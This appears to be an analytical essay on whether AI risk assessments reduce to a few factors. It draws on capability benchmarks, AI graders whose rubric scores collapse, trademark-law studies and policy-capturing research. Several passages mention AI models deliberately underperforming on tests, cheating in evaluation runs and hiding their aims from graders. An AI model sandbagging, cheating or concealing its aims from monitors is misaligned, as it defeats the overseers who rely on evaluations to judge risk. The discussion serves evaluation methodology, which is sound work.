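METR's time horizon, a widely cited measure of AI progress, is another single score. METR times people on a set of tasks, then estimates how long a task, measured in human time, a model can complete. When Epoch launched its index, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of that horizon. An assessment that cites both measures as separate signs of rapid progress may count much the same thing twice.

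*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evidence on public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

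This is probably because developers can train models by reinforcement (rewarding success over many attempts) when a computer can check the answer. Such training is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

A gap in performance between coding and judgement doesn't prove that judgement is a separate factor. The models that are best at coding could also be the best at judgement, even if they all score lower on it, and the two would then correlate strongly. The evaluation-design task can't settle this, because if every model fails, the scores don't vary and no correlation can be calculated. A test that every model passes is just as uninformative statistically, but the two tests have very different implications for safety, because the first model to pass the hard one might change a safety decision.

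METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. Higher scores on checkable tasks can't support that conclusion by themselves, so METR needed some other reason to think that the gains didn't carry over to the rest of a researcher's job.

### Safety evidence that need not follow capability

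The studies above mostly measure what models can do. Developers also rely on evidence about how models tend to behave, how well safeguards work and how much a model helps people in practice. This evidence could add independent information that another coding benchmark doesn't.

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, found that many benchmarks presented as measures of safety correlated strongly with general capability. A developer could use such benchmarks to report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model.

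Safeguards are the clearest case of evidence that can vary separately from capability. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra filters on biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has more permissive ones for vetted users. Because the underlying capability is the same, no capability benchmark run without the filters could distinguish the two, but a test of what an ordinary user can get out of them would show a difference.

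Safeguards may still correlate with capability across models, because developers tend to put stronger protections on stronger models. For example, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's filters a wider safety margin than it otherwise might have because the model was better at hacking. This correlation comes from company policy and could disappear if that policy changes.

Behavioural tendencies are less predictable. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable model when it came out, but its results on the standard tests of harmful requests, user wellbeing and bias were mixed compared with Mythos 5. METR counted more runs with cheating for Claude Opus 4.6 than for the older Opus 4.5. Two comparisons can't establish a correlation, but they show that a developer can't assume a more capable model will behave better.

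Human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, probably overlap partly with measures of general capability. A more capable model should give better advice, but the result also depends on who takes part, how well they use the model and what the control group can find online. In Anthropic's 2025 weapons-planning trial, the stronger model helped more, as expected from its general capability, but the trial was small.

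Random error in small trials weakens correlations, so their results can look independent of the benchmarks even when they are not. If uplift had a true correlation of 0.9 with general capability, but only 40% of the variation in trial results reflected real differences, the observed correlation would be about 0.57 even with perfectly measured benchmarks. A low correlation is therefore evidence of independence only if repeated trials give similar results.

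### One unusual model

A strong correlation between measurements across models describes what usually happens, but a safety assessment is about one model, and the cases that matter most are often exceptions to that pattern.

Take two tests with a correlation of 0.79. Knowing a model's score on the first reduces the uncertainty about the second, but the remaining spread is

$$\sqrt{1-0.79^2} \approx 0.61$$

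of the original. If the scores follow a bell curve, a model that is exactly average on the first test has about a 5% chance of being more than one standard deviation above average on the second. The chance would be 16% if the tests were unrelated. So the first test helps, but a developer that skipped the second would occasionally miss a model with an unexpected strength.

Even the 5% figure depends on the new model resembling the old ones. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get a low general score despite being very capable in their field. It publishes separate indices for maths, software and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index includes many tests that the general index leaves out.

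A model that deliberately underperforms would be a worse exception. If it did badly on biology tests but normally on everything else, the mismatch between its biology score and its general score would be a warning, because the two normally agree. A developer that dropped the biology tests as redundant would lose this warning as well as the biology score.

A test that has been redundant so far can still be decisive. If biology results had matched the general trend for twenty models, and the twenty-first did far better in biology than its general score suggested, that result alone could decide the risk assessment.

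### Graders that give the same mark several times

The overlap can also come from the grader. Developers and evaluators increasingly use AI systems to grade answers and transcripts when there is no single correct answer. METR, for example, used one to look for signs of deliberate underperformance in GPT-5's written reasoning. These graders often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria they score separately before giving an overall verdict.

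Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether four AI graders judged each criterion separately, as instructed. For each of the 500 difficult user requests in the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark, the grader compared a model's answer with a reference model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. If all the pairs were at that level, the five scores would provide about as much information as 1.1 unrelated scores. Conciseness was less correlated with the other criteria than most were, but Feuer and colleagues found that this was partly because the graders ignored it in their verdicts. Some graders, especially GPT-3.5 Turbo, often failed to give a usable score for safety.

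The study then asked how well the five scores explained each grader's own verdicts, allowing for curved relationships and interactions between criteria.

| Grader | Variation in verdicts that the rubric left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

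DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores on the criteria mostly moved together, but they barely predicted its verdicts. This is odder than ordinary collapse, in which a few factors would still predict the outcome. Either something outside the rubric was influencing the verdicts or they were largely random. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) uses the same measure and runs the grading five times to estimate the random part. It uses the same benchmark and almost the same graders, so it extends the method more than it confirms the finding.

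Arena-Hard Auto converts individual comparisons into ratings like those used in chess, and this step hid the problem. The five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in the resulting overall ratings, so someone who saw only the final table would think the graders had followed their rubric almost perfectly.

All four graders are much weaker than current models, and Feuer and colleagues studied only one benchmark with one rubric. Newer graders may separate the criteria better. But the problem also appears elsewhere. In their critique of AI grading, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), Chehbouni and colleagues note that graders often confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance. METR also found that models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is another reason for caution wherever grading needs judgement.

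A grader like this could make a safety assessment seem to come down to a few factors when the underlying evidence doesn't. Suppose a developer asks one to score thousands of transcripts for deception, sabotage, power-seeking and disregard for instructions. If the grader forms one general impression of each transcript and bases all four scores on it, the scores will rise and fall together. An analyst would find one large component and might conclude that these tendencies occur together in the model, or that the developer needs to track only one of them. If the tendencies were in fact unrelated, a correlation of 0.93 between scores would mean that 93% of the variation in each score came from the grader's general impression.

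The same effect can produce false reassurance. A reader may trust four low scores more than one because they look like separate findings, although the grader has effectively answered one question four times. If the grader's general impression was wrong because the model had hidden its aims well, all four scores would be wrong too.

Grading each criterion in a separate request may not be enough to remove the overlap between scores. When Feuer and colleagues tried it, the raw scores changed dramatically but the ranking of the models stayed the same. The better models may really have been better on most criteria, or the same overall judgment of an answer may have influenced each of its scores. A more revealing check would use transcripts that staff have written to contain exactly one fault. If a transcript is deceptive but otherwise blameless, and the grader marks it down on all four criteria,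 the overlap comes from the grader.

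## What studies of court opinions found

Some people make assessments the way an AI grader does when it forms one impression of a transcript and records it under four headings. American judges often have to work through a list of factors in writing before they give a result, and they have done so many thousands of times. Legal scholars have studied these opinions to find out which factors the results follow. AI developers have made too few determinations for a similar study.

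Most of the studies concern trademark law. When a company sues a rival over a similar brand name or logo (a "mark"), the main question is usually whether consumers are likely to be confused about who makes the product. Each of the thirteen federal appeals courts answers it with its own list of six to thirteen factors. All the lists include the similarity of the two marks, how closely related the goods are, evidence of actual confusion, and the strength of the plaintiff's mark. All but one include the defendant's intent. Other common factors are how careful the buyers are and whether the two companies advertise in the same places. Judges regularly say that no single factor is decisive and that the side favored by more factors doesn't automatically win.

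### Predicting the winner from one finding

Beebe (2006), in *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement*, collected the 331 reported federal trial-court opinions from 2000 to 2004 that made substantial use of such a test. For each, he recorded which side every factor favoured and who won. He left out counterfeiting and licensing cases, where he expected nearly all the factors to favour the same side.

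His main analysis used 192 of the opinions. Of these, 146 were rulings on whether to grant a preliminary injunction, an order to stop using a mark while the case continues, and 46 were rulings after a trial without a jury. Plaintiffs won 102 of the 192, so always predicting a win for the plaintiff would have been right 53% of the time. Predicting from the judge's finding on similarity alone would have been right 90% of the time. Adding the finding on proximity raised this to 96%, and using five factors raised it to 97%.

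Beebe got these figures from classification trees. A classification tree is a series of questions, each of which either settles the prediction or leads to the next question. His five-factor tree worked like this:

| Question, asked only about opinions not yet settled | Opinions settled | Predicted winner | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did similarity fail to favour confusion? | 71 | Defendant | 71 |
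| Did the defendant intend to confuse people? | 65 | Plaintiff | 65 |
| Was there evidence of actual confusion? | 21 | Plaintiff | 21 |
| Did proximity count against confusion? | 13 | Defendant | 12 |
| Did the mark's strength favour confusion? | 12 | Plaintiff | 11 |
| None of the above | 10 | Defendant | 6 |

The tree needed an average of 2.22 questions per opinion. Its last step was barely more accurate than a coin toss. Beebe also chose the question order that best fit these same opinions, so the later steps might do worse on new ones.

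The circuits' own statements about which factor matters most are a poor guide to these results. Different circuits have called similarity, proximity or actual confusion the most important factor, and they rarely make clear whether they mean that the factor does matter most or that it should.

Similarity between the marks seems to work as a threshold that a plaintiff has to meet but gains little by exceeding. When the two companies sold competing goods, plaintiffs won 88% of the time if the marks were identical and 81% if they were merely similar, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

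The two-factor and five-factor trees are almost equally accurate but give different impressions of what matters, because proximity comes second in one and intent in the other. The table shows why. When judges found the marks similar, plaintiffs won all 65 cases in which the judge also found bad intent but only 37 of the 56 in which the judge didn't. Intent is therefore related to the outcome, but adding it to similarity corrects none of the 19 wrong predictions, because the best guess is that the plaintiff wins with or without bad intent.

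So a factor can be closely tied to the result even if it adds nothing to the accuracy of a prediction. This matters because claims that an assessment comes down to a few factors usually rest on how little accuracy the other factors add.

### Why Beebe avoided regression

The usual way to study a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression, which gives each factor a weight and adds up the results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+\dots+b_nx_n$$

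Here *p* is the chance that the plaintiff wins, each *x* is a finding on one factor, and each *b* is a weight that the software estimates.

Beebe gave three reasons for not relying on it. First, some findings always occurred with the same outcome. For example, plaintiffs lost every case in which the judge found that similarity weighed against confusion. To fit those cases, *p* has to be zero, which makes the left side of the equation minus infinity. The software then reports an enormous weight and margin of error for similarity, neither of which means much.

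The factors were also strongly correlated, so few cases could show which ones the judges were responding to. This makes the estimated weights unreliable.

His third objection was that an equation that adds up all the factors is a compensatory rule, in which one factor can offset another. A judge who rules for the defendant as soon as the marks look different isn't following such a rule, and a tree can represent that judge's decision directly. None of the regressions Beebe tried fitted the opinions as well as the two-factor tree.

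Trees don't solve the problem of correlated factors, though, because a factor in the tree may be a proxy for another. They also don't show how judges reasoned. Beebe warned that little in the opinions suggested judges had considered the factors one at a time, in the tree's order, and stopped when they had an answer.

### When the other factors fall into line

In most circuits, a trial judge who skips a factor risks having the decision sent back or reversed, so a judge who has made up their mind after two or three factors still has to write something about the rest. The judges in Beebe's sample left out fewer than 10% of the factors on average.

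Beebe measured what happened to the rest with a stampede score:

$$S=\frac{f-a}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of factors the judge considered, *f* the number that favoured a finding of confusion and *a* the number that didn't. If every factor favours confusion the score is 1, if none does it is −1, and an even split gives 0.

| | Judge found confusion likely | Judge found it unlikely |
|---|---|---|
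| Opinions | 102 | 90 |
| Average stampede score | 0.72 | −0.46 |
| Injunction rulings with every factor on the winner's side | 28 of 78 (36%) | 11 of 68 (16%) |

With eight factors, a score of 0.72 means about seven favoured the plaintiff and one didn't, while −0.46 is closer to a six-to-two split for the defendant. Judges who ruled for the plaintiff wrote much more one-sided opinions than judges who ruled for the defendant.

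Beebe offers several explanations for this difference. Companies seldom sue unless they expect to win at least a few factors, so even losing plaintiffs have some factors in their favour. A ruling for the plaintiff usually forces the defendant to change its conduct, and a judge may want a stronger-looking opinion to justify that and protect the ruling on appeal. Findings of bad intent or actual confusion may also influence how a judge assesses the other factors. In 34 of the 49 opinions with both findings, every factor favoured the plaintiff.

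The first explanation doesn't involve stampeding at all, and the scores alone can't separate it from the other two.

There is also some evidence that judges will keep findings that go against their conclusions. When they found that the marks weren't similar, only about half of the other factors they considered also counted against confusion. In 18 of the 331 opinions, the losing side had won more factors than the winning side.

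Differences between circuits don't settle the matter either. When judges in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, found confusion, their average score was 0.59, compared with 0.77 elsewhere. Their average was lower even though the circuit has been especially insistent that judges discuss every factor, which might be expected to produce more padding. Beebe suggests that these judges had more practice with the test, but judges in the Ninth Circuit also saw many of these cases, and their average was 0.80.

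### Four thousand decisions by a trademark board

Beebe had to read the opinions himself, which limited how many he could include. Reichert used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to read about 4,000 decisions that the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board issued from 2000 to 2025. The Board is the government tribunal that decides disputes over whether a company can register a trademark, and it uses a list of thirteen factors.

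The model scored each factor from −5 to +5 and had to support each score with a quotation from the decision. Each score recorded how the Board had described the factor, not the model's own assessment of the marks. Some decisions compared several pairs of marks, and Reichert counted each comparison separately.

The results changed somewhat between his draft and Reichert's published article, which covers 4,651 comparisons.

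| Way of predicting the result | Accuracy in the draft | Accuracy as published |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on similarity and relatedness of goods | 99.37% | 99.46% |
| Regression on all thirteen factors | 99.79% | 99.18% |
| Predict confusion only if both main factors favour it | 99.52% | 99.55% |

The other eleven factors made the predictions slightly better in the draft and slightly worse in the published version. Reichert cross-validated the published regressions, testing them on cases he hadn't used to fit them. A model with thirteen factors can pick up accidental patterns in the cases used to fit it, and those patterns don't help predict new ones. Both differences are tiny, and the main finding is the same in both versions. The simple rule, which has no fitted weights, was wrong about 21 times in 4,651.

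Comparisons within one decision aren't fully independent, because they have the same authors and often much of the same evidence. The number of comparisons therefore makes the finding look a little better supported than it is. This affects the margin of error more than the accuracy, and it couldn't plausibly make a rule with 99% accuracy a weak one.

In *Only 2 of 13 DuPont factors decide nearly all US TTAB cases*, Robertson (2026) reports Reichert's view that the law should now be simplified. Whether it should depends on why the other eleven factors don't improve the predictions.

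### Registration and infringement

One possibility is that the Board rarely gets any evidence on them. The legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet raised this in *Reading list and comments* (2025), a blog post on the draft. She objects that registration decisions consider marks in the abstract, whereas infringement decisions take in all the relevant context. Evidence of actual confusion or of intent, she notes, is especially unlikely in a registration dispute. She also thought Reichert had understated how important intent was in Beebe's results.

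If nobody submits evidence on intent, intent has no effect on the Board's decisions, but it could still be decisive in a case where such evidence was submitted. The Board's record therefore can't show that intent is unimportant in general.

Reichert has since repeated the study on infringement cases in *Factors and Fictions*, which covers 10,977 federal opinions from 1970 to 2025. In comparisons where the court had considered both similarity and proximity, those two factors predicted the outcome with more than 93% accuracy. The pattern held in every circuit, although the circuits' lists of factors differ in length, order and wording. Reichert submitted the results to the US Supreme Court in July, in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Thomas A. Reichert in Support of Neither Party* (2026), for a case about who should decide how strong a mark is.

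The two studies largely confirm each other, as Reichert says, but their error rates differ a lot. Tushnet (2026) gives the federal figure as 93.5% in *IPSC Breakout Session 3 Trademark Confusion & Consumer Perception*, her notes on a conference where he presented the work. At that rate, the two factors are wrong in about one in 15 federal cases, compared with about one in 220 at the Board. Tushnet's objection would predict this difference, because courts hear more of the evidence that could outweigh the two main factors.

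According to the notes, Reichert found patterns in these exceptions. When both main factors favoured confusion but the court found none, there was often no actual confusion, the buyers were sophisticated, the defendant had acted in good faith or the plaintiff's mark was weak. Reichert calls these factors "defeaters". He also found "substitutes", mainly a famous mark or bad intent, that led to a finding of confusion even though one of the main factors was weak or divided.

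Reichert writes in his brief that the secondary factors flip the two-factor prediction in fewer than 7% of comparisons. This restates the 93% accuracy and doesn't fully measure the secondary factors' influence. Some of the misses may come from coding errors or inconsistent judges. But the figure also leaves out every case in which a secondary factor pushed towards the result that the two main factors already predicted, as bad intent did in Beebe's data.

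The language model could also have made the fit look too good. It read whole opinions, including the result, so knowing who won might have affected how it interpreted an ambiguous passage about similarity. Reichert tried to guard against this by having it extract the findings separately from the result and tie each one to a quotation. People also reviewed 1,002 of its codings. The brief reports that 97% were right about which side a factor favoured, but Tushnet's notes give 100% for the side and 97% for how strongly the factor weighed.

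If 3% of the codings on each main factor were wrong at random, the two-factor rule would misjudge roughly 6% of the cases in which both factors really favoured confusion, and it could hardly reach 99.55% at the Board. So either the model made fewer errors on the main factors there, or its errors were biased towards the outcome of the case. If the figure of 100% is right, the problem mostly disappears. Giving the model each passage with the conclusion removed would test for this bias better than either figure does.

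### Earlier replications

Two smaller studies came between Beebe's and Reichert's. In 2010 Kevin Blum and co-authors looked at fifteen years of opinions from the federal trial court in Manhattan. According to Reichert, they mostly confirmed Beebe's results and also found similarity to be the most important factor. Their study was only partly independent of Beebe's, because a quarter of his opinions came from the same court and their longer period seems to include his.

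*Trademark Confusion Revealed* (Lim, 2022) found that, to shorten the analysis, courts either "economize" by discussing only a handful of factors or "fold" some factors into others. A judge who folds one factor into another treats the two as one question, and so openly acknowledges that they are redundant.

| Study | Opinions | Factors that did most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Beebe | 331 from federal trial courts, 2000–2004 | Similarity and proximity, with intent and actual confusion important when present |
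| Blum and co-authors | Fifteen years from one trial court | A few, above all similarity |
| Lim | 188, from federal appeals courts | Similarity, proximity and actual confusion |
| Reichert, registration | About 4,000 from the Board, 2000–2025 | Similarity and proximity |
| Reichert, infringement | 10,977 from federal courts, 1970–2025 | Similarity and proximity, with more exceptions |

The studies found that a few factors predict most results and that similarity is one of them. They differ on how much intent and actual confusion add to the prediction. All of them rely on what judges wrote, so their agreement can't rule out a problem that affects written opinions in general.

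### Disputes that never reach an opinion

Most trademark disputes settle without a court opinion. Beebe and Reichert both cite economists' usual explanation that parties settle when the likely winner is obvious and keep litigating when each thinks it could win. This would explain why plaintiffs win about half the time in both sets of data. Reichert considers this selection of close cases an advantage, because minor factors should matter most in them.

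It's less of an advantage than it seems. A case can be close because reasonable people disagree about whether the marks are similar. But the coder records only the Board's written finding on similarity, which looks clear and predicts the result however hard the question was to settle.

Settlement can also hide a decisive factor. Suppose defendants always gave in when the plaintiff had an email proving that the defendant had copied the mark on purpose. Such an email would never appear in an opinion, so a study of opinions would give this evidence no weight, even though it ended every dispute in which it was present.

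### Findings written to fit the result

At the conference, the law professor Mark McKenna made an objection that applies to all of these studies. According to Tushnet's notes, he argued that the degree of similarity between two marks or two products is "not found in nature". When judges decide how similar the marks are, they have everything else in mind, including who buys the products and how crowded the market is. The other factors may therefore affect the result through the finding on similarity. If they do, two factors would predict nearly every case even though judges had used all of them.

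Reichert answered that he was measuring opinions, not reasoning. McKenna replied that Reichert's reform proposals still make assumptions about the reasoning. Reichert accepted that a crowded market can change how similar two marks seem. One of his proposals was for the parties to exchange less evidence at the start. If McKenna is right, a court that adopted this proposal would lack some of the information it needed to judge similarity.

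The result can also influence the findings. Beebe's explanation for stampeding draws on coherence-based reasoning, a theory that the law professor Dan Simon and his colleagues developed and tested in psychology experiments. Simon argues that as people use the evidence to reach a conclusion, the conclusion they are forming also changes how they see the evidence.

People start with considerations that point in different directions. As they lean towards one answer, the considerations that support it come to seem stronger and the others weaker, until the choice looks fairly easy. In Beebe's account of the research, people's views of the individual points when they decide differ from their views before they began and from their views some time later. The shift comes before the decision and helps produce it, so it isn't just an excuse made up afterwards.

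A single consideration can set this off. Simon and his co-author Keith Holyoak compared it to the Necker cube, a line drawing that can seem to face either of two ways. If someone fixes on one corner as the front, the rest of the cube changes to match. Beebe thinks a finding of bad intent may work like this in trademark cases. A judge who decides that the defendant was trying to trick people may then sincerely see the marks as more alike.

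This is a serious difficulty for anyone who codes opinions. Suppose that the evidence on some minor factor agrees with the result in a fraction *q* of cases. When it disagrees, judges write it up as agreeing in a fraction *s* of those cases. The written finding then agrees with the result in a fraction

$$q+(1-q)s$$

of all cases. If the factor has no connection with the result, *q* is 0.5. If judges bring 60% of the mismatches into line, the written finding matches the result 80% of the time, and the factor looks like a fairly good predictor although it had no influence at all.

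The apparent influence of the main factors can be inflated in the same way. If the actual evidence on similarity agreed with the result in 85% of cases, and judges wrote their findings to match the result in nine-tenths of the rest, the written findings would agree with the result 98.5% of the time. A very accurate rule is therefore weaker evidence of how judges decide than it appears, because some of its accuracy may come from how they write their opinions.

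Reichert acknowledges this in his brief. He reports that findings "herd", meaning they agree with the result far more often than ten separate assessments could. For example, courts that rate a mark as stronger are much more likely to find confusion, but the strength rating adds little once the two main factors are known. He suggests that judges may sometimes match the rating to a conclusion they have already reached. He also reports that this matching is measurably weaker in the Board's drier, more clinical decisions, and that the two-factor pattern still holds there. That is some reason to think the pattern isn't only an effect of how decisions are written, but it doesn't rule out McKenna's explanation.

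Extra coding cannot recover what a judge thought of each factor before settling on a result, because the opinion contains only the judge's final assessment.

### Does every balancing test collapse?

Reichert thinks the trademark results are one case of a general pattern. His multifactor collapse hypothesis, stated in a summary of his research, is that elaborate balancing tests routinely reduce to a few operative factors in practice, even while courts insist on considering everything. He is working on a paper that argues this for nine areas of law. A peer-reviewed version of his study of the Board is due in 2027.

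In American copyright law, courts use four factors to decide whether someone may use copyrighted material without permission, a defence known as fair use. Beebe studied fair-use opinions in 2008 and again in 2020. When Reichert suggested at the conference that his questions could be applied to fair use, the law professor Betsy Rosenblatt replied that somebody had already done this. According to Tushnet's notes, she said that whether a use is "transformative", roughly whether it adds something new, tends to predict the outcome. She thought this finding affects how the other factors work but doesn't make them unimportant.

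Her distinction is useful because it separates prediction from influence. Suppose a court finds that a parody of a song is transformative, then concludes that people won't buy it as a replacement for the original. The first finding predicts the second, but the harm to sales is still a real question, because the result might change if evidence showed that people did buy the parody instead.

Several factors also influence the outcome of the trademark test, at least in Beebe's data. Plaintiffs lose when the marks are too different. Among the 121 opinions in which similarity favoured the plaintiff, four other factors still separated winners from losers. Plaintiffs won all of these cases in which the judge found bad intent. Where the judge didn't, they won all 21 cases with evidence of actual confusion and only 16 of the other 35. The proximity of the goods and the strength of the plaintiff's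 mark separated most of the wins from the losses in those 35.

This looks more like a two-stage test, with a requirement first and some real weighing afterwards, than a test that has shrunk to one or two factors. Beebe found the two-stage description tempting but thought it missed how strongly intent and actual confusion seemed to affect the first-stage findings.

Even if the hypothesis is right, courts shouldn't necessarily drop the minor factors. Rosenblatt told Reichert that he might have identified a problem rather than a solution, since people may want those factors to influence decisions more than they do now. For example, she said juries should perhaps take the sophistication of buyers more seriously.

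### From judges to AI developers

The trademark studies are more useful as a warning about AI developers' reports than as an estimate of how many factors the developers use. Judges and AI developers both write up the findings that support their own conclusions. Simon's research suggests that these findings can shift towards the conclusion without anyone meaning to mislead. Every section of a risk report may be reassuring because the model is safe, or because the people writing it had come to believe that it was.

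In some ways a developer's report deserves less trust than a court opinion. A judge usually has no stake in the outcome, hears evidence from two opposing sides, and may have the ruling reviewed by an appeals court. A developer has a commercial interest in the answer, chooses many of its own tests, and often faces no opponent with access to the same evidence. Outside reviewers such as METR provide some opposition, but they have mostly worked with information the developer gave them.

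The statistics carry over less well to AI risk assessments. Trademark plaintiffs and defendants each win about half the time, so a rule that is right in 96% of cases is clearly better than guessing. But if a developer decided that 19 out of 20 models were below a threshold, a rule that always predicted "below" would be right 95% of the time without using any evidence. Trademark judges have also used much the same factors for decades, while developers keep changing theirs.

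The direction of any stampeding in AI risk assessments is also hard to predict. Judges wrote their most one-sided opinions when they ruled for the plaintiff. If they did so because they felt a need to justify disrupting someone's business, developers might be most one-sided when they impose costly restrictions on a model. If they did so because they feared being overruled, developers might be most one-sided when they clear a model for release, since outside critics are more likely to attack that decision.

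At least one developer has reported evidence against its own conclusion. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was below the threshold, but of the six kinds of evidence in that decision, three looked worrying and three reassuring, which would give a stampede score of 0. Anthropic evidently didn't make every finding fit its conclusion. However, the even split doesn't show how it weighed the findings, and a company can report a worrying result and then explain it away.

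AI developers can also keep records that judges rarely publish. The five employees who changed their answers in Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6 may have been making honest corrections, but because their first answers were kept, METR could see that the findings had changed and in which direction.

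## How many factors experts use in other fields

Psychologists who study expert judgement can often avoid findings written to fit a result by setting the factors themselves. In a method called policy capturing, they give a doctor, judge or manager a series of cases with every factor filled in, collect the decisions, and work out which factors predict the decisions.

### Capturing a policy

*Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001) illustrates the method with a 1996 study by Sensibaugh and Allgeier of nine juvenile court judges in Ohio. The judges had to say whether pregnant teenagers were mature enough to decide on an abortion without their parents' consent.

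The researchers used 48 invented cases. For each, they recorded six factors: the girl's age, her intelligence, her ability to accept responsibility, how her present choices would affect her future, whether someone had forced the decision on her, and how well she understood its benefits and risks. They combined the factors in a way that kept them nearly uncorrelated. After each judge had decided all the cases, the researchers fitted a regression equation to that judge's answers, choosing a weight for each factor so that the weighted sum matched the answers as closely as possible. They then compared these weights with the judge's own ratings of how important each factor was, which added up to 100.

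The judges reported using all six factors about equally. In the equations fitted to each judge's answers, only two to four factors had a statistically significant weight. The equations explained 25% to 56% of the variation in the answers.

A judge may have used a factor even if its weight isn't statistically significant. With 48 cases, six uncorrelated factors and an equation that explains 40% of the variation, a factor has to account for about 6% of the variation to reach significance. A judge could therefore give some weight to all six factors and still appear to use only three.

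The method is based on the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which people see the world through a set of imperfect clues, as if through a lens. Each clue is related to the truth on one side of the lens and to the person's judgement on the other. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) credits Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond with applying this model to clinical judgement, which led to much of the later work on policy capturing.

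Policy capturing needs only the judgement side of the lens model, so researchers can use it where nobody can learn the right answer. If a magistrate keeps a defendant in custody, for example, nobody finds out whether that person would have offended on bail.

### Hoffman's judges

*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) is one of the earliest and most influential papers on the method. Hoffman wanted weights that would show how much of a person's judgement each factor accounted for, and ordinary regression weights don't always do that. Suppose one factor correlates 0.4 with the judgement, another has no correlation with it, and the two factors correlate 0.707 with each other. Regression gives them weights of 0.8 and −0.566, so the factor uncorrelated with the judgement seems to matter a lot.

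Hoffman's solution was the relative weight:

$$w_i = \frac{\beta_i r_i}{R^2}$$

where *β* is the regression weight when all the scores are on a common scale, *r* the factor's correlation with the judgement, and *R*² the share of variation that all the factors explain together. In the example, the relative weights are 1 and 0. When the factors are uncorrelated, a relative weight is the same as an effective weight. When they are correlated, Dhami notes, different measures of importance rank them differently.

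Two of Hoffman's participants judged the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each, and did it again several days later. A weighted sum of the nine correlated at 0.95 with one participant's judgements, which was higher than the correlation of 0.88 between that participant's first and second attempts. For the other participant, the weighted sum's correlation was 0.83.

Hoffman also asked each participant to divide 100 points among the pieces of information according to their importance. The less predictable participant's points closely matched the fitted weights. The more predictable participant's points differed greatly from the fitted weights on three of the nine pieces, so people can evidently judge consistently without knowing how much weight they give each piece of information.

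One psychologist, who rated people's sociability from eight personality scales, described an elaborate method in which some scales mattered only in pairs, and only when both scores were extreme. Hoffman built these rules into a model, and its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, but a plain weighted sum reached 0.91. The psychologist had also overrated the importance of the two pairs. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but admitted that it was reckless to generalise from one person.

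### About three factors each

*Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reviewed several hundred studies of how people use information in judgement. Dhami cites this review and one by Brehmer from 1994 as finding that equations fitted to people's judgements contain about three factors on average. Some studies found people who used only one. In 143 studies that Dhami and her colleagues examined, researchers gave participants between 3 and 38 factors.

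"About three" is a rough figure. Another review, from 1988, concluded that there were too few adequate studies to say how many factors a person typically uses. Studies can also count too few factors or too many. Small samples hide weak factors, as in the Ohio study, but researchers have rarely tested their equations on new cases, so some factors may look important by chance. Researchers also tend to present only the factors they already consider relevant.

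The average, even if it is right, applies to individual experts. Three experts who each rely on three factors could use nine different factors between them, so a committee may respond to more of the factors on its list than any one member does.

### Recognising one's own policy

Experts usually report using more factors, and weighting them more evenly, than the equations fitted to their judgements show. In one early experiment, students reported giving the factors roughly equal weight, but their judgements followed one factor closely and ignored another.

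This might be because people don't know how they decide. Or they may report every factor they looked at, including those that made no difference, or name the factors they think they ought to use. They may also mean something other than a regression weight by "importance", and few people are used to putting importance into numbers. How people are asked for the weights seems to matter less. Researchers compared seven methods, including ratings and dividing up 100 points, and all gave similar results. The stated weights matched the fitted ones more closely with three factors than with seven.

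In studies published in 1989 and 1992, Reilly and Doherty showed people several fitted policies, each a list of weights, and asked them to pick out their own. According to Dhami, people were quite good at this. They seem to know something about their own weights that they can't easily state, although the difficulty of the task depends on how different the other policies are.

When a developer's committee says that it weighed the totality of the evidence, it may be honestly reporting what it read and discussed, but its members could still be wrong about which findings influenced their decision.

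### English bail decisions

Dhami applied policy capturing to magistrates, who hear most criminal cases in England. When they adjourn a case, they can release the defendant unconditionally, set conditions such as living at a particular address, or order custody. The law lists some factors to consider and lets magistrates consider any others they think relevant.

In a study that Dhami and Peter Ayton published in 2001, 81 magistrates decided invented cases that varied on nine factors:

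- the defendant's gender, race and age
- the seriousness of the offence
- the strength of the prosecution's case
- previous convictions and bail record
- ties to the community
- what the prosecution asked for
- what the police had decided about bail

The factors could be combined in 7,776 ways. Dhami chose 27 combinations in which the factors were uncorrelated, added seven cases for testing predictions and repeated seven to check consistency. She analyzed conditional bail and custody together as "punitive" decisions.

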